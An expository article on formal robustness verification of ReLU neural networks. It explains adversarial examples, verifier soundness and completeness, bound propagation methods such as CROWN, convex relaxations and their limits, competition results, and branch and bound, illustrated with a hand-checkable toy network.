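# Direct, discretised, attack-based and inductive guarantees of neural network robustness

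## What robustness verification asks, and four kinds of answer

Researchers in neural network verification, a field of computer science, try to determine whether a trained network has a given property on every input in a given set. The property they have studied most is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's decision.

Interest in robustness grew out of adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2014. An adversarial example differs very little from an input that the network classifies correctly, often too little for a person to notice, yet the network assigns it to another class. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's classification from red traffic light to green. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*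 (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example by three conditions: it lies within some distance of the original input, a human would give both the same label, and the network does not. The definition does not require malicious intent. Verifiers cannot check how a human would label an input, so in practice they replace the second condition with the assumption that any input close enough to the original should receive the same label.

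Accuracy on test images cannot establish that a network is robust, because it covers only those images and not the ones near them. Researchers have tried several other approaches, and the word "verified" now covers results of very different strength. These results can be grouped by the kind of evidence behind them: a proof about a whole region of inputs, a check of finitely many inputs, the failure of an attack, or an inductive argument. This grouping is not standard, and some methods fit more than one category.

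### The network, the region and the margin

A ReLU network computes a function f from a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image, to a list of scores, one per class. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer leaves out the ReLU, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score.

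Every ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, f is therefore a linear function plus a constant, and the whole network is made of many such pieces joined at their edges. Verification is difficult because there can be so many pieces. Four ReLUs allow up to 16 patterns, and each additional unit doubles the maximum.

The input region C is the set of inputs over which the property should hold. For robustness around one example x₀ it is usually

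C = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

Mathematicians call this a ball of radius ε in the maximum norm, although it is shaped like a box because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, and a common choice of ε is 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale. Even if the values change only in whole steps, the box can contain 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than two thousand digits.

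The margin h(x) is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

h(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_i(x) ).

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) states the verification question in the form that most of the field uses, which is whether the margin h(x) > 0 for all inputs x in a region C. A positive margin means a correct classification, and a tie counts as a failure. The property holds exactly when the smallest margin in C is positive, so the question is equivalent to a minimisation problem.

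The order of the quantifiers matters in defining local robustness. Huang and colleagues explain it in prose as the existence of one label that scores highest at every input in the region. Their printed formula reverses the quantifiers and requires only that, for every input, some label scores at least as high as all others. Every network meets this condition, since every input has some top-scoring class. The slip is harmless there because the accompanying prose is correct, but the guarantees in later sections differ in exactly this way, by what comes after "for all".

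The region can surround a single input, or it can cover the whole input space or a stated part of it. Robustness is called local in the first case and global in the second. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmarks of the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a family of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collision. Each network takes five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and the properties cover parts of that five-dimensional space. Another benchmark, cersyve, uses the entire bounded state space of a control task as its region.

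### Three verdicts

A verifier takes a network, a region and a property and returns a verdict of proved, refuted or unknown. A refutation should come with a counterexample, an input in the region at which the property fails. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once. The "unknown" verdict includes cases where the verifier runs out of time.

Most tools check whether a counterexample exists, meaning some x in C with h(x) ≤ 0. In the competition, a query describes this counterexample in a common language, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives that language a formal syntax and semantics. If the solver shows that no input satisfies the description, the property holds. Result tables in this literature therefore list "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a failure.

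A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Kwiatkowska and Zhang state completeness as two conditions: the algorithm never returns "unknown", and every violation it reports is real. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" meets both of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's conditions for completeness.

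Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe soundness and completeness by the errors each rules out. In their terms, a sound verifier misses no violations but may raise false alarms, while a complete one raises no false alarms but may miss violations. Their scheme has only two verdicts, so its false alarms include cases that a tool with a third verdict would report as "unknown".

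Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, and every known method that is both sound and complete can take exponential time in the worst case. Meng and colleagues write that verifiers in practice usually give up one of soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time. A complete verifier may therefore give no answer within a practical time limit. For one 2026 competition benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and on 14% of the questions about the worst-affected network.

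### Sound on paper, sound in practice

A bug can make a program unsound even when the algorithm it implements is sound. Such bugs are hard to catch because when one tool reports "proved" and no other tool can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is correct. Zhou and colleagues recall a case from the 2023 competition, in which the verifier Marabou reported success on every instance of a vision transformer benchmark and no participant could refute any of the results. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in Marabou's use of an external solver.

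To address this, Zhou and colleagues built networks with known counterexamples. For half of the examples in each set, they chose a perturbed input in advance and trained the network to misclassify it and to withstand attacks everywhere else. They discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 across 26 networks. Any verifier that reported "proved" on one of those instances had a bug. The test revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three well-established tools.

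The competition penalises such errors heavily. A correct proof or refutation earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, any tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and a valid one settles the dispute. In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, and the organisers recorded one incorrect result against it. They recorded 94 against NeuralSAT and 955 against Agate, which its author describes as an early work in progress. These counts can be too high because they include violations reported without a counterexample, which may be real. They can also be too low because a false proof goes undetected if no competitor finds a counterexample to it.

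Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property of a slightly different function from the one that runs. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program computes in floating-point arithmetic and rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues point out that the first version of the query language gave users no way to state which of the two they meant; the new version attaches a numeric type to every input and output.

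The difference shows when the margin is close to zero. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly in the region. If the network's computed output meets the constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

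### Two ways to fall short of completeness

Some techniques are non-complete because they may return "unknown". The main example is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the neurons' values layer by layer. If the lower limit for h is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, either the network has a counterexample or the limits were too loose, and the method cannot distinguish these cases.

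Other techniques always give an answer, but to a narrower question. The DLV tool, from *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), exhaustively searches a family of manipulations that the user specifies or the tool selects. Bastani and colleagues' method, from *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), looks for counterexamples only in the region around the original input where the network is linear.

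The second shortfall is more dangerous because a "yes" to the narrower question looks exactly like a "yes" to the original one, whereas "unknown" is plainly inconclusive. Someone who takes the narrower "yes" as an answer to the original question turns an exact answer into an unsound one, even though the program has no bug.

### Four sentences

Written out in full, the four kinds of guarantee are different statements about the same h and C:

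- Direct: for every x in C, h(x) > 0.
- Discretised: for every x in G, h(x) > 0, where G is a finite set of points standing in for C.
- Attack-relative: the attack A, run on this network and region with these settings, returns no x in C with h(x) ≤ 0.
- Inductive, in one sense: a statement P holds at the start, and whenever P holds at step k it holds at step k + 1. In the other sense: n inputs drawn from a distribution D support, with confidence 1 − δ, the claim that h(x) ≤ 0 has probability at most p under D.

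A direct guarantee implies the discretised one for every G inside C, and it implies that no attack can succeed within C. The reverse implications do not hold. A finite check does not rule out violations between its points unless a further premise limits how fast h can change there, and an attack may fail because it is weak, even if the network is not robust. One counterexample from any source refutes the direct claim, so many verifiers begin with a quick attack and start the slower proof only if the attack fails. A single run can therefore involve two of the four kinds of answer.

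The word "inductive" has two unrelated meanings. One is mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every case from a base case and a step. The steps may be the layers of a network or the moments of a controlled process. The cersyve benchmark covers the step of such a proof. Its tasks are to check whether every state that a neural safety certificate marks as safe meets the safety constraint, and whether any single step leaves this set of states. If no step does, every state in the set meets the constraint, and the process starts inside the set, which is the base case, then the set is an invariant and the process meets the constraint at every later moment. Such a proof, if it succeeds, gives a universal guarantee as strong as any direct one.

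In philosophy and statistics, induction means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Its conclusion can be wrong even when the reasoning is done correctly, and it depends on where the samples came from. A network may satisfy "h(x) ≤ 0 has probability at most one in a million" and still have a counterexample inside the region. The two senses of induction have little in common except that both go from some cases to all or most of them.

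### Earlier ways of sorting the methods

In 2017 Rudy Bunel and colleagues compared verifiers for piecewise linear networks and left out four earlier methods because none provided complete verification. Two were DLV and Bastani and colleagues' method. The third, Pulina and Tacchella's method from 2010, enclosed each smooth activation function between piecewise linear ones and tightened the enclosure whenever it produced a spurious counterexample. They tested it on networks with fewer than ten neurons. The fourth, Xiang and colleagues' method, computed a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce.

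Two years later, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) distinguished more finely among three of them, listing Xiang and colleagues' method as incomplete, DLV as unsound, and Bastani and colleagues' method as complete but only within a single linear piece. Xiang and colleagues' method falls short because it can return "unknown". The other two both answer a narrower question, though the paper describes them differently.

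Huang and colleagues' 2018 survey, later revised, sorts verification methods by the guarantee they give. An exact guarantee establishes whether the property holds. A one-sided guarantee gives a lower or upper bound on some quantity, such as the greatest value an output can take, which may be enough to prove the property. A converging guarantee gives both bounds and narrows the gap between them. A statistical guarantee attaches a probability to the claim.

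The two orderings agree on Xiang and colleagues' method, since a sound but incomplete method gives a one-sided bound. They disagree on the other three. The survey places Pulina and Tacchella's method under exact guarantees, presumably because its refinement loop can in principle turn an inconclusive answer into a definite one. It places Bastani and colleagues' method under statistical guarantees because the method reports two statistics, the frequency and the severity of adversarial examples, whereas Bunel and colleagues had judged the method by its underlying constraint solving.

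DLV is the hardest method to classify. Huang and colleagues, whose survey shares an author, Xiaowei Huang, with DLV, credit it with converging bounds and a guarantee of finding a misclassification if one exists. Bunel and colleagues call it unsound. Both descriptions are defensible, because the guarantee holds for the manipulations that DLV searches and extends to the whole region only if those manipulations are fine enough to leave nothing out. Huang and colleagues note that later work supplied a condition for this, based on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A finite check proves the result for the whole region if this condition is met; otherwise, "unsound" is the safer label.

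Neither ordering exactly matches the four sentences above. Direct guarantees cover both the survey's exact and one-sided classes. The survey has no class for attack-relative claims, because Huang and colleagues hold that attacks and defences cannot by themselves certify a network, and they treat them in a separate chapter. Their statistical class matches induction from samples, but proof by mathematical induction has no heading of its own. Meng and colleagues instead classify methods by the kind of problem they translate the question into, which places DLV under discretisation.

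### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences easier to see. It has one input x between 0 and 1, three hidden ReLU units and two classes. The correct class always scores 0.5. The other class scores 100 times the sum in square brackets below, so the margin is

h(x) = 0.5 − 100 [ ReLU(x − 0.32) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.33) + ReLU(x − 0.34) ].

Up to x = 0.32 all three units output zero and h is 0.5. Between 0.32 and 0.33 only the first unit is active, and h falls with slope −100, reaching −0.5 at x = 0.33. The second unit then becomes active, with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so h rises at the same rate and returns to 0.5 at x = 0.34. Above x = 0.34 all three units are active. Their slopes sum to zero (1 − 2 + 1 = 0), as do their constants, so h stays at 0.5 up to x = 1.

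The margin is negative only within 0.005 of x = 0.33. The property also fails at the two end points, where h is exactly zero, so the bad inputs form the interval from 0.325 to 0.335, or 1% of the input range. The spike runs from 0.32 to 0.34, and the function is flat outside it and gives no sign of the spike. Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples are a similar but realistic case. They kept the planted misclassifications shallow because they had found that attacks located a planted point more easily when the error there was large.

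The maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 around x₀ = 0.5 is the whole range from 0 to 1. The right verdict for it is "refuted", because x = 0.33 is a counterexample. For the ball of radius 0.1 around the same point, which runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the right verdict is "proved".

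## Direct guarantees from bounds on the network's output

To give a direct guarantee, a verifier computes a lower bound L on the margin over the whole region and checks that L is positive. The best possible L is the true minimum of h, but that is hard to find, so most fast verifiers use a relaxation to compute a lower value. They replace the network's exact equations with looser conditions that every real run of the network satisfies, then minimise the margin under those conditions. Loosening the conditions cannot raise the minimum, so a positive result proves that the network is robust throughout the region. With more than two classes, the verifier bounds the correct class's lead over each rival separately and keeps the smallest bound.

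### Interval propagation

The simplest relaxation gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit and ignores all relations between neurons. Suppose the inputs to a layer satisfy lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, and one of its neurons computes z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. This sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight sits at its upper limit. It is largest in the opposite case:

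z_low = b + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over positive wᵢ) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over negative wᵢ)

z_high = b + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over positive wᵢ) + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over negative wᵢ)

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the neuron's output lies between ReLU(z_low) and ReLU(z_high). These two numbers are input bounds for the next layer, and the calculation continues layer by layer until it reaches the scores. It takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary run of the network.

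In the toy network from the previous section, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the outputs of the three hidden units, so that

h = 0.5 − 100a₁ + 200a₂ − 100a₃.

When x ranges over [0, 1], the units' outputs range over [0, 0.68], [0, 0.67] and [0, 0.66]. Interval propagation combines the worst case for each unit and gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 68 + 0 − 66 = −133.5, although the true minimum is −0.5.

Each of the three ranges is exact, but combining them introduces an error. The figure of −133.5 requires the first and third units to be at their maximum, which happens only at x = 1, while the middle unit is at zero, which happens only for x up to 0.33. No input meets both conditions, but the interval calculation does not account for all three units depending on the same x.

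Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, shows this loss of dependence in an even smaller network, which adds x to −x and so always outputs zero. For x between 0 and 1, interval propagation adds the range [0, 1] to the range [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1].

The loss of precision can make the method fail even where the network's margin is constant. On [0.5, 1] the toy network's margin is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 68 + 34 − 66 = −99.5, because it combines the middle unit's value at x = 0.5 with the other units' values at x = 1. For any interval of width w in this flat part, the bound is 0.5 − 200w, so the method can prove the property there only on intervals narrower than 0.0025.

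### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x for as long as possible. It encloses each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers, and carries the resulting formulas back to the input before putting in any numbers.

Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit simply passes z on, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero, so neither case needs a relaxation. The remaining units, with l < 0 < u, are called unstable. For these,

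αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, from height 0 at z = l to height u at z = u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It is at or below zero for negative z and at or below z for positive z, so it never rises above the ReLU.

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) used such lines to build CROWN, a general method that works for several kinds of network, including ReLU networks.

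1. Find limits l and u for the input of every hidden unit, either by intervals or by running the steps below with that unit in place of the margin.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The new expression is never greater than the margin.
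4. Write the units' inputs as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the network's input.

The result is a single linear function, with h(x) ≥ A·x + c for every x in C. Its minimum over a maximum-norm ball has a closed form. Each coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, which gives

L = A·x₀ + c − ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|).

In the toy network on [0, 1], the first and third units have negative weights, so their upper lines apply. These are a₁ ≤ 0.68x and a₃ ≤ 0.66x. The middle unit has a positive weight and takes its lower line, a₂ ≥ α(x − 0.33). Substituting all three gives

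h(x) ≥ 0.5 − 66α + (200α − 134)x.

The terms in x now partly cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. With α = 0.67 they cancel completely and leave the constant −43.72, the best bound any slope gives. The error is about a third of the interval method's, but the bound is still far below −0.5.

No unit is unstable on [0.5, 1], so the method does not need to relax any. The terms in x cancel exactly and L equals 0.5, so the method proves the property on the whole interval at once.

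Zonotopes, which Albarghouthi presents as the remedy for lost dependence, also preserve information about how neurons depend on one another. They describe each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. In the network that adds x to −x, the shared variable appears once with each sign and cancels, so the answer is exactly zero. An unstable ReLU adds a new variable, and the enclosure becomes a parallelogram with two sides of slope u/(u − l).

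Zhang and colleagues allowed any activation function that two lines can enclose, including the smooth sigmoid and tanh. They bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. By comparison, they report that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours to find the nearest adversarial example for a network with 300 neurons. Linear bounds take more computation than intervals, because the limits in step 1 may need a separate backward pass for every layer. In that case, the computation grows with the square of the network's depth.

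### Choosing the slopes

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give much tighter bounds than others. In the toy network, α = 0 gives −133.5, the same as the interval result, and α = 1 gives −65.5.

A natural rule is to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which gives slope 1 when u is greater than −l and slope 0 otherwise. CROWN chooses its slopes adaptively using a similar rule, whereas its predecessor, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. For the toy network's middle unit, minimising the area gives slope 1 and the bound −65.5, while parallel lines happen to have the ideal slope of 0.67. The adaptive rule did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the proved radius by up to 26%. Still, a line that fits its own ReLU well does not necessarily give the best bound on the margin, because that bound depends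 on how the errors of different units combine.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore optimises the slopes, a method that became known as α-CROWN. The method starts from some choice of slopes, computes L and its gradient with respect to every α, adjusts the slopes to raise L, and repeats. (The paper's printed formula takes a minimum over α, but the best lower bound is the maximum.) Every intermediate value of L is a sound lower bound, so the result is valid even if the optimiser never reaches the best slopes. The calculation runs entirely on graphics processors and, according to the paper, is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the corresponding linear program.

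The slopes in early layers also affect the limits l and u of later units. Better slopes tighten those limits, which brings the two lines around each later ReLU closer together. α-CROWN improves the slopes and the limits together. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, builds on this calculation. When the bounds don't settle a problem, it uses branch and bound to split the problem into smaller ones. Ladner and colleagues list the additions that now let it handle transformers, pooling layers and general computation graphs.

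### Linear programs, duals and semidefinite programs

A linear program can use both extreme lower lines, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, at once. Together with the upper line they form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The program keeps all the weighted sums exact, allows each unstable unit any point in its triangle, and finds the lowest margin. In the toy network this minimum is again −43.72, so a well-chosen single slope gives the same bound as the triangle there. In deeper networks a linear program can give much tighter bounds than linear bounds with poorly chosen slopes, but it is slower and harder to run in parallel.

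Dual methods give similar bounds. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) drops the equations that link each layer to the next and instead adds a term to the objective for each one, equal to the amount by which the equation fails times a number called a multiplier. In a real run of the network every equation holds, so these terms are zero and the objective is unchanged. Without the equations, the minimisation covers more cases, so its minimum can't be higher than the true one. Every choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid bound. The problem also splits into small problems, one for each neuron, with simple solutions. An optimiser adjusts the multipliers to improve the bound, and the user can stop it at any time. For ReLU networks, the method's best bound equals that of the triangle linear program.

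Semidefinite relaxations work with products of neuron values. The conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU output a with input z. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed replacing each product with a new variable, collecting the new variables in a matrix, and requiring only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, as every true matrix of products is. Because the matrix has entries for pairs of neurons, the relaxation can represent some of the interactions that are lost when each ReLU is relaxed to a triangle separately.

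*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes semidefinite methods as generally the tightest convex relaxations, but too computationally demanding for deep networks without further approximation. One recent hybrid, SDP-CROWN, adds semidefinite constraints to linear bound propagation to reduce the computation required. When a layer has only one neuron, however, the triangle relaxation can give a tighter bound than a semidefinite one.

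### Guarantees from smoothness

A limit on how fast the margin can change also yields a direct guarantee. Let K be a Lipschitz constant of h in the maximum norm, so that moving every coordinate by at most r changes h by at most Kr. Starting from h(x₀), the margin cannot reach zero before r reaches

radius = h(x₀) / K.

The rule is exact for a linear margin on an unbounded input space, where K is the sum of the absolute weights. For other networks, it can greatly underestimate the radius. The toy network has margin 0.5 at x = 0.6 and is flat around that point, but its steepest slope anywhere, in the spike, is 100. K is therefore 100, and the rule guarantees a radius of only 0.005. The nearest point where the property fails is x = 0.335, so the true radius is 0.265, which is 53 times as large.

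The right value of K is hard to compute for a large network. It is easier to multiply together a norm of each layer's weights and use the product instead, as Szegedy and colleagues did in their original paper on adversarial examples. In the toy network that product is 400, and the proved radius falls to 0.00125. Zhang and colleagues classify the guarantees from such products as trivial because they are so loose.

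In 2001, long before adversarial examples drew attention to robustness, Zakrzewski applied bounds on a network's rate of change to the accuracy of trained networks. Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), replaced the global constant with a local one, which applies only within some distance R of the input. The proved radius is either R or the margin divided by the local constant, whichever is smaller. In the toy network, h is flat within 0.26 of x = 0.6, so the local constant there is zero and the proved radius is the full 0.26.

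The local constant is difficult to bound soundly. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this analysis requires a differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU, and that a closed formula is hard to obtain for deeper networks.

A later method, CLEVER, handles large ReLU networks by estimating the local Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients. It gives an estimate rather than a certified radius, because the samples may miss the steepest gradient. CLEVER therefore belongs with the methods that generalise from samples, as does randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over random noise.

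### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many relaxation methods, each tighter or faster than the last. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that most of these methods, including CROWN and the zonotope methods, approximately solve a linear program that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a tighter bound than the exact solution of this program, a limit they called the convex relaxation barrier. The barrier also applies to dual methods, and even the dual of the exact, unrelaxed problem gives no better bound.

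They then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. For small networks they solved the linear programs exactly, including two for every hidden neuron, to get the tightest possible limits l and u. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their results as accuracies, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The first result column gives attack accuracy, and the other three give certified accuracy. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour.

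| Training | ε | Under attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| On the fast bound itself | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

In the middle row, the best triangle bound certifies 38.4% of the test images, while the exact solver proves 65.6% robust. So at least 27% of the images are robust, but no method subject to the barrier can certify them. Removing all the shortcuts from the fast method gained only about ten percentage points. In the bottom row, where training has already pushed the network towards small relaxation errors, even the fast bound comes close to the exact answer. The barrier is therefore a serious obstacle for networks trained without verification in mind, but training for verification can make it a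 minor one.

Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program. This is consistent with the barrier because their linear program used fixed limits l and u from a method that needs less computation. Salman and colleagues' program recomputes the limits as tightly as the triangle relaxation allows, and α-CROWN cannot give tighter bounds than that.

### Relaxing several neurons together

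The barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU separately. The toy network shows what a method can gain by treating them together. For every x, the first unit exceeds the second by at most 0.01, and the second is never smaller than the third. Rewriting the margin in terms of these differences gives

h = 0.5 − 100(a₁ − a₂) + 100(a₂ − a₃) ≥ 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5.

Adding two facts about pairs of neurons tightens the bound from −43.72 to the exact minimum. Multi-neuron relaxations automate the search for such facts. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows more generally that every piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network with a single hidden layer that multi-neuron relaxations analyse exactly.

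Relaxation works less well on deeper networks. It replaces a layer's possible outputs with a convex set that contains them. If only a weighted sum follows, the smallest such set gives the exact minimum, because the lowest value of a weighted sum over that set always occurs at a real output. If another ReLU layer follows, one of the extra points in the set may lead to a margin lower than any the network can produce.

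*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the barrier to multi-neuron relaxations, proving that they remain incomplete no matter how much computation they use. They become complete only if the verifier also rewrites the network into an equivalent one or divides the region into convex pieces.

Computation is the more immediate limit, because constraints on groups of neurons take a lot of it and the number of possible groups grows quickly. As a compromise, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes selecting a few neurons by a heuristic, computing joint constraints only for those, and using single-neuron bounds for the rest.

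*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past the barrier, while still treating neurons separately. It relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so that the constraints refer to the individual inputs of the sum and not only to its total. This relaxation is tighter than the triangle, and a fast version of the method outperformed the best possible method subject to the barrier on standard test networks. It would give no improvement in the toy network, because each unit there has only one input.

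### Limits of interval analysis

Interval propagation is much looser than the triangle relaxation, yet it has been one of the most successful tools for training networks that a verifier can certify. Training can compensate for the looseness by finding weights for which the bound is tight. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) asked in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* whether such weights always exist.

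Their main theorem concerns three points on a line, with negative labels at −2 and 2 and a positive label at 0. Balls of radius 1 around these points just touch. The theorem is that no ReLU network, whatever its size or architecture, lets interval analysis prove the correct label at every radius below 1.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a network exists, its output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so it must be zero at −1, and by the same reasoning it is zero at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, the range that interval analysis computes for some interval strictly between them includes that output. The computed range for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore contains zero, even though the network is positive everywhere on that interval. Interval analysis fails there, which contradicts the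 assumption.

For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a stronger result that does not need the regions to touch. Take points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. For any α up to 1, intervals cannot prove any such network robust at radius α around ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, which is nine points at radius 0.5. A robust network for these points always exists, even though intervals cannot prove it robust. They construct one from three ReLUs per point with weights in the proportion 1, −2, 1, the same pattern as the spike in the toy network.

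Mirman and colleagues offer these theorems as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between the best certified accuracy at the time, about 60%, and the best ordinary accuracy, above 95%, but the theorems do not quite establish this. The result for networks of any depth requires balls that come arbitrarily close to touching, and the balls used on image benchmarks are usually far smaller than the distance between images of different classes. The other result covers only networks with one hidden layer. Earlier work by the same three researchers had shown that suitable deeper networks can approximate any continuous function while keeping the interval bounds almost exact. So at any fixed radius below 1 there is a network that interval bounds can certify, although this result does not show whether training can find it.

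### What "unknown" means

When one of these methods returns "unknown", the lower bound L that it computed on the minimum margin is zero or negative. This shows only that the minimum margin is at least L, so, as Xu and colleagues write, "No conclusion can be drawn" about whether the property holds.

A very negative L is no more informative than a slightly negative one. Interval propagation gives −1.5 on [0.32, 0.34], which contains the toy network's whole spike, and −99.5 on [0.5, 1], where the network is robust. The difference reflects the widths of the two intervals, and the method returns "unknown" for both. The exact bound on the first interval is −0.5, which is also negative, so only a counterexample such as x = 0.33 would settle that case.

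Every region that contains a counterexample is among the unknowns, so faults are more common there than elsewhere. How much more common depends on how loose the method is. In the middle row of Salman and colleagues' results, the fast bound fails to certify 71.3% of the test images, but the exact solver proves more than half of those robust. A low certified accuracy can therefore come from a fragile network, a loose verifier or both.

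The wording in some papers hides this. Maleki and Adibi write that a verifier with a loose bound identifies a robust input as "non-robust", and they count such cases as false negatives, but the verifier has only failed to prove that the input is robust. In their experiments on an MNIST classifier for which at most 48% of the inputs could be robust, a linear-programming verifier certified 14% and a semidefinite one only 22%, partly because it often failed to converge. Maleki and Adibi then ran the linear-programming verifier first and used the semidefinite one only on the inputs left undecided. Together the two certified 36% and left 12% undecided. This took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite verifier alone.

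## Splitting the problem until the bounds decide it

A bound that is too loose on a whole region is often tight enough on part of it. When a verifier cannot decide a problem, it can split it in two, bound each half, and split again wherever the bound is still negative. If every piece ends with a positive bound, the property holds on the whole region, because the pieces cover it. This procedure, called branch and bound, turns the incomplete methods of the previous section into complete ones, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

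### The algorithm

Most verifiers for image networks split on whether a ReLU is on (its input z is at least zero) or off (z is negative). Once its state is fixed, the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop, which is given below with a check for counterexamples added.

1. Put the original problem, with no unit fixed, in a queue.
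2. If the queue is empty, report "proved". Otherwise take a problem from it and compute a lower bound L on the margin.
3. If L is positive, this problem is settled, so return to step 2.
4. If not, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or negative, report "refuted" and return that input.
5. Choose an unstable unit and add two problems to the queue, one with the unit on and one with it off. If no unit is unstable, solve the remaining linear program exactly, which either settles the problem or gives a counterexample.
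6. Return to step 2.

The loop must end, because a network with K ReLUs has at most 2ᴷ on/off patterns.

In the toy network, the best linear bound on the whole range from 0 to 1 was −43.72. Suppose the verifier splits on the middle unit, which switches at x = 0.33. When that unit is off, x is at most 0.33, so the third unit is off too. Only the first unit is unstable, with an input between −0.32 and 0.01. Its upper line is a₁ ≤ x/33, which gives

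h(x) ≥ 0.5 − 100x/33.

This is lowest at x = 0.33, where it equals −0.5. The network's own margin at that input is also −0.5, so the verifier has found a counterexample after one split.

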